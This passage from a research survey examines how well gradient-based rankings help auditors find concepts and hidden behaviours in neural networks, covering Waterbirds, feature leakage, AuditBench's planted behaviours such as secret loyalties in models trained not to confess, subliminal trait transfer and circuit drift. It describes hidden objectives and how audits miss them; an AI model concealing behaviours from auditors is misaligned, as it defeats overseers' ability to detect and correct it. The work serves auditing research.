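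The Waterbirds result is convincing. Concepts that scored above 0.55 mostly showed background, and removing them helped the worst group far more than removing random concepts did. However, the researchers chose the threshold after seeing how scores related to background on this dataset and on a simpler one with coloured digits. CelebA is the fairer test because they reused the threshold there. The average gain on CelebA was 10.4 points, but the result of removing random concepts had an uncertainty of ±17.9 points, so the advantage over random removal is uncertain. On the coloured digits, removing the flagged concepts had mixed effects. No concept in an unbiased digit model scored above 0.7, but concepts that scored between 0.55 and 0.7 could still be flagged wrongly.

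It is also unclear how much of the success is due to the gradient. In the networks used for Waterbirds and CelebA, little more than a linear classifier follows the chosen layer, and there are only two classes, so the gradient has the same direction on every false negative and differs only in length. The step size is 20,000, so the step probably overwhelms the original activations and leaves nearly the same concepts active in all the false negatives. For a concept that the step switches on in false negatives and off in false positives, the score then depends mainly on how often the concept was active beforehand in each group. In that case the gradient would only identify which concepts favour the class, and the rest of the ranking would come from the choice of misclassified images. Comparing this ranking with one based only on the difference in frequency would show how much the gradient adds.

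This method works poorly on a confident, accurate model because the model makes few errors. If it gets 1% of 1,000 audit images wrong, the auditor has only ten images to divide among classes and types of error. Vitry and colleagues suggest using stress tests or shifted data to produce more errors.

### Gradients that highlight an empty block

Planted tests show that input gradients, which rank pixels, can highlight pixels that play no part in the current decision. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli built images from two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contained a handwritten digit that determined the class, and the other contained a fixed pattern that carried no information. A useful ranking should put the digit's pixels first, but in ordinarily trained networks the gradients highlighted both blocks. In networks trained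 to resist small adversarial changes to the image, they highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues call the problem feature leakage, meaning that the gradient marks places where the digit appears in other images. This happens even in a simple detector whose output is v · (top block) + v · (bottom block), where v is a template for the digit. The gradient with respect to each block is v, whichever block contains the digit, because the gradient measures how the network would respond to a digit in that block.

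The same could happen to a component ranking that uses the norm of the activation gradient, since a later layer may be sensitive to a head that is currently inactive. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the change in activation, which would give such a head a score near zero. This is an inference, because the experiments tested only pixels.

In an older and less demanding check, Adebayo and colleagues tested in 2018 whether explanations of image classifiers change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised, as they should if they reflect what the model has learned. According to Shah and colleagues' summary of this and related work, plain input gradients passed, while gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which alters the backward pass) did not. Yet plain gradients highlighted the empty block, so a score can pass a randomisation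 check because it depends on training and still give the wrong answer. An auditor could still repeat a component ranking on an untrained model and discard the original ranking if the order is nearly the same.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

In the tests closest to a real audit, researchers plant a whole behaviour in a large language model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. They trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess to it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was correct.

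The researchers compared 13 configurations. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 51.6% to 58.0% with the three best tools, which used a second model to write many varied prompts and collect the answers. One of these tools has the model continue raw text outside the chat format.

Five configurations used the model's internals:

- Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features, gave little benefit.
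- The logit lens, which reads likely tokens off a middle layer, also gave little benefit.
- Activation oracles, which describe activations in words, beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.
- Steering the model with a direction derived from confessions also beat ordinary chat on 8 behaviours.
- Steering with a direction for honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

These five tools averaged 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations.

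None of AuditBench's 13 configurations ranked anything by gradient, so the benchmark cannot show how much a gradient ranking would help. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* lists behavioural probes, data analysis and sparse autoencoders, but not gradients, as the tools used in earlier audits, including one by Marks and colleagues in 2025.

The atlas study's search ranks learned features without using gradients. It first builds a dictionary of features shared by several reference models, then learns a second dictionary from whatever part of the audited model's activations the first cannot reconstruct. A planted objective should end up in the second dictionary, because the reference models lack it. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three on each of two models. The researchers also tried an ordinary sparse autoencoder and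 a pairwise comparison of models on one of the two models, and neither ranked the planted objective first. A search inside the model can therefore find a planted objective when the auditor has suitable models to compare with the audited model.

None of these audits tests whether ranking heads, neurons or weights by gradient leads an auditor to a hidden objective. The closest evidence comes from memorised labels and sentences, which are much simpler than a conditional behaviour such as a secret loyalty.

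Researchers could test gradient rankings by training a behaviour into a model while letting only a few chosen heads change, then ranking all heads by the gradients of several target quantities and measuring recall of the chosen heads. They should also ablate the chosen heads together to check that they carry the behaviour. Comparing the results with a ranking by activation size would show whether the gradient adds useful information. Training a second, harmless behaviour into the whole model would prevent the changed weights from being used to identify the chosen heads.

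High recall might still not make audits more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could surface accurate evidence that the investigator failed to use, because it neglected the tool, could not tell useful evidence from noise or did not turn the evidence into a hypothesis. The last problem would be especially likely with a list of heads, since "head 12 in layer 40" does not suggest what the behaviour might be.

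#### A gradient that predicts whether a trait will spread

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) studied how a teacher model's outputs can pass a planted trait to a student model even when they never mention the trait. It used the gradient to predict whether this would happen, not to rank components. The score, called coverage, is the cosine between the first update that the teacher's outputs would cause in the student and the change the teacher underwent when it acquired the trait. The gradient is taken at the start of the student's training, before convergence can shrink it.

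In a small image network, coverage strongly predicted transfer, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.95. The direction of the update mattered there, not its size. In language models, preferences for particular words spread instead through similarities between tokens in the output matrix. Coverage correlated with transfer in one family of models but was no better than chance in another, and changing the initialisation that coverage depends on did not stop the transfer. Madl warns that a low coverage score can then give false assurance. This is only an analogy for component rankings, but it is a reason not to assume that a gradient score validated in a toy network will work on a language model.

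### Locations that move during further training

Even a correct ranking can go out of date. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and tracked whether the circuits for several tasks stayed in place. They found the circuits with a pruning method and measured the importance of each connection by patching, so the study does not test gradient rankings.

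Fine-tuning changed the circuits substantially, and it changed attention matrices much more than MLP matrices. This happened even on tasks the model could already do. On a gender task where accuracy began above 85%, fine-tuning replaced many of the critical components, and changes also occurred when accuracy started at 100%.

Their main measure, circuit distance, adds up the absolute changes in the connections' effects, so it does not distinguish a change in the circuit's location from a change in its connections' strength. If two connections have effects of 4 and 2 before fine-tuning and 6 and 3 afterwards, the distance is 3, although their order is the same. If the effects become 2 and 4 instead, the order reverses and the distance is 4. The replacement of components in the gender task is better evidence that locations move than a large distance alone.

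Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use a circuit from the current model to decide which weights to train next. Auditors have a similar problem when a developer updates a model after the audit, or when the only published circuit comes from the base model. They need to recompute the ranking on the version under audit, especially for attention heads. Likewise, in planted tests, researchers who confine a behaviour to chosen heads and then train the whole model further must check that the behaviour still depends on those heads before using them as the answer key.

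### When the concept score measures something else

An auditor who searches a model for a concept needs a number to represent it, and that number may track something else. Suppose the auditor trains a probe to detect an applicant's gender from the model's activations. In the training applications, 95% of the women mention netball and 95% of the men mention football. A probe that relies only on the sport will be right 95% of the time on these applications, so its high accuracy doesn't show that it detects gender.

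Now suppose the probe's score is 0.1 times the strength of gender in the activations plus 1.0 times the strength of the sport. One head adds 2 units of gender and another adds 3 units of the sport. Gradient times activation scores them 0.2 and 3.0, which puts the sport head first. Patching gives the same two numbers because the score is linear. Reliability checks like the one in Screen-Flag-Fix will also pass, because they test whether the gradient predicts the effect of patching, which it does exactly. The problem is that both methods measure effects on the probe's score, which weights the sport ten times as heavily as gender.

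The remedy is to test the score on examples where the concept and its likely substitutes are uncorrelated. This probe would do little better than guessing on applications in which gender and sport are unrelated. Separately, an auditor can misread a correct score by confusing the components that produce a concept with those that use it.

The CelebA experiment shows how hard it can be to tell what went wrong. Gender was the planted attribute, yet no flagged concept had a correlation above 0.4 with the gender labels. An automatic labelling tool described the patches for one flagged concept as "hair", "human hair" and similar, and the researchers thought it captured the shape and length of hair, not its colour. One explanation is that the search failed because its concepts come from small patches, while gender shows in the whole face. Another is that the model relied on hair length and other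 visible traits that go with gender, rather than on gender itself. The gain in accuracy from removing these concepts fits the second explanation. In that case the gender labels were an imperfect answer key, and an auditor who insisted on a gender score might have overlooked the cues that drove the model's decisions.

A score can also be too broad. When Chang and colleagues removed the neurons that the learned mask had selected for one memorised address, GPT-2 XL also forgot other addresses. Similar confusion occurred between poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the mask had picked up neurons for a whole category, or the model really uses shared neurons for related texts. An auditor who looked for a preference for one brand of dessert and found heads that respond to food in general would face the same ambiguity.

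Subtracting the scores for closely matched control prompts helps to filter out components that also respond to related concepts. Dankers and Titov's correction with correctly labelled examples works this way. The controls must be close to the concept. Prompts about other desserts would cancel the score of a head that responds to food in general, but prompts about arithmetic would leave that head on the list.

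### Prompts that never evoke the concept

A perfect concept score is useless on prompts where the concept is absent. If a head produces the same output on the clean and corrupted prompts, then a′ − a is zero, so its attribution patching score is zero too, however large the gradient. Activation patching also gives zero because it replaces the head's output with an identical one, so the two methods agree even though both miss the head.

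Searches that learn their concepts from data have the same limitation at an earlier stage. In the experiments with coloured digits, Vitry and colleagues found that the audit images had to include colour, but colour did not have to correlate with digit as it did in the training data. Without colour, the factorisation has no examples from which to build a colour concept, and the gradient cannot rank a concept that is not on the list.

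For rare triggers, simple arithmetic shows how many prompts an audit may need. If a fraction q of the auditor's prompts would evoke the behaviour, the chance that n independent prompts include none of them is

(1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 1%, a sample of 50 prompts misses the behaviour 61% of the time, and a sample of 300 misses it 5% of the time. If the trigger is a phrase the auditor would never think of, q is zero and a larger sample of the same kind does not help.

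The choice of prompts may have held back some of the internal tools in AuditBench. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle all used activations from 50 generic investigation prompts, whereas behaviours such as a secret loyalty may appear only in particular contexts. The benchmark does not isolate this cause, but its most successful tools were the ones that produced varied prompts. This suggests that auditors using gradient rankings could also first use such tools to find prompts on which the model behaves oddly, and then compare its internals on those prompts and on matched ordinary ones.

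Before trusting a ranking, the auditor can check how much the concept score varies across the prompts. If it barely varies, the ranking rests on small differences that probably have nothing to do with the concept. Wide variation is more encouraging but not enough, because a model with a hidden loyalty to one country may internally represent that country in every conversation about it and act on the loyalty in only a few. To find the components behind the loyalty, the auditor needs at least one prompt where the model acts on it.
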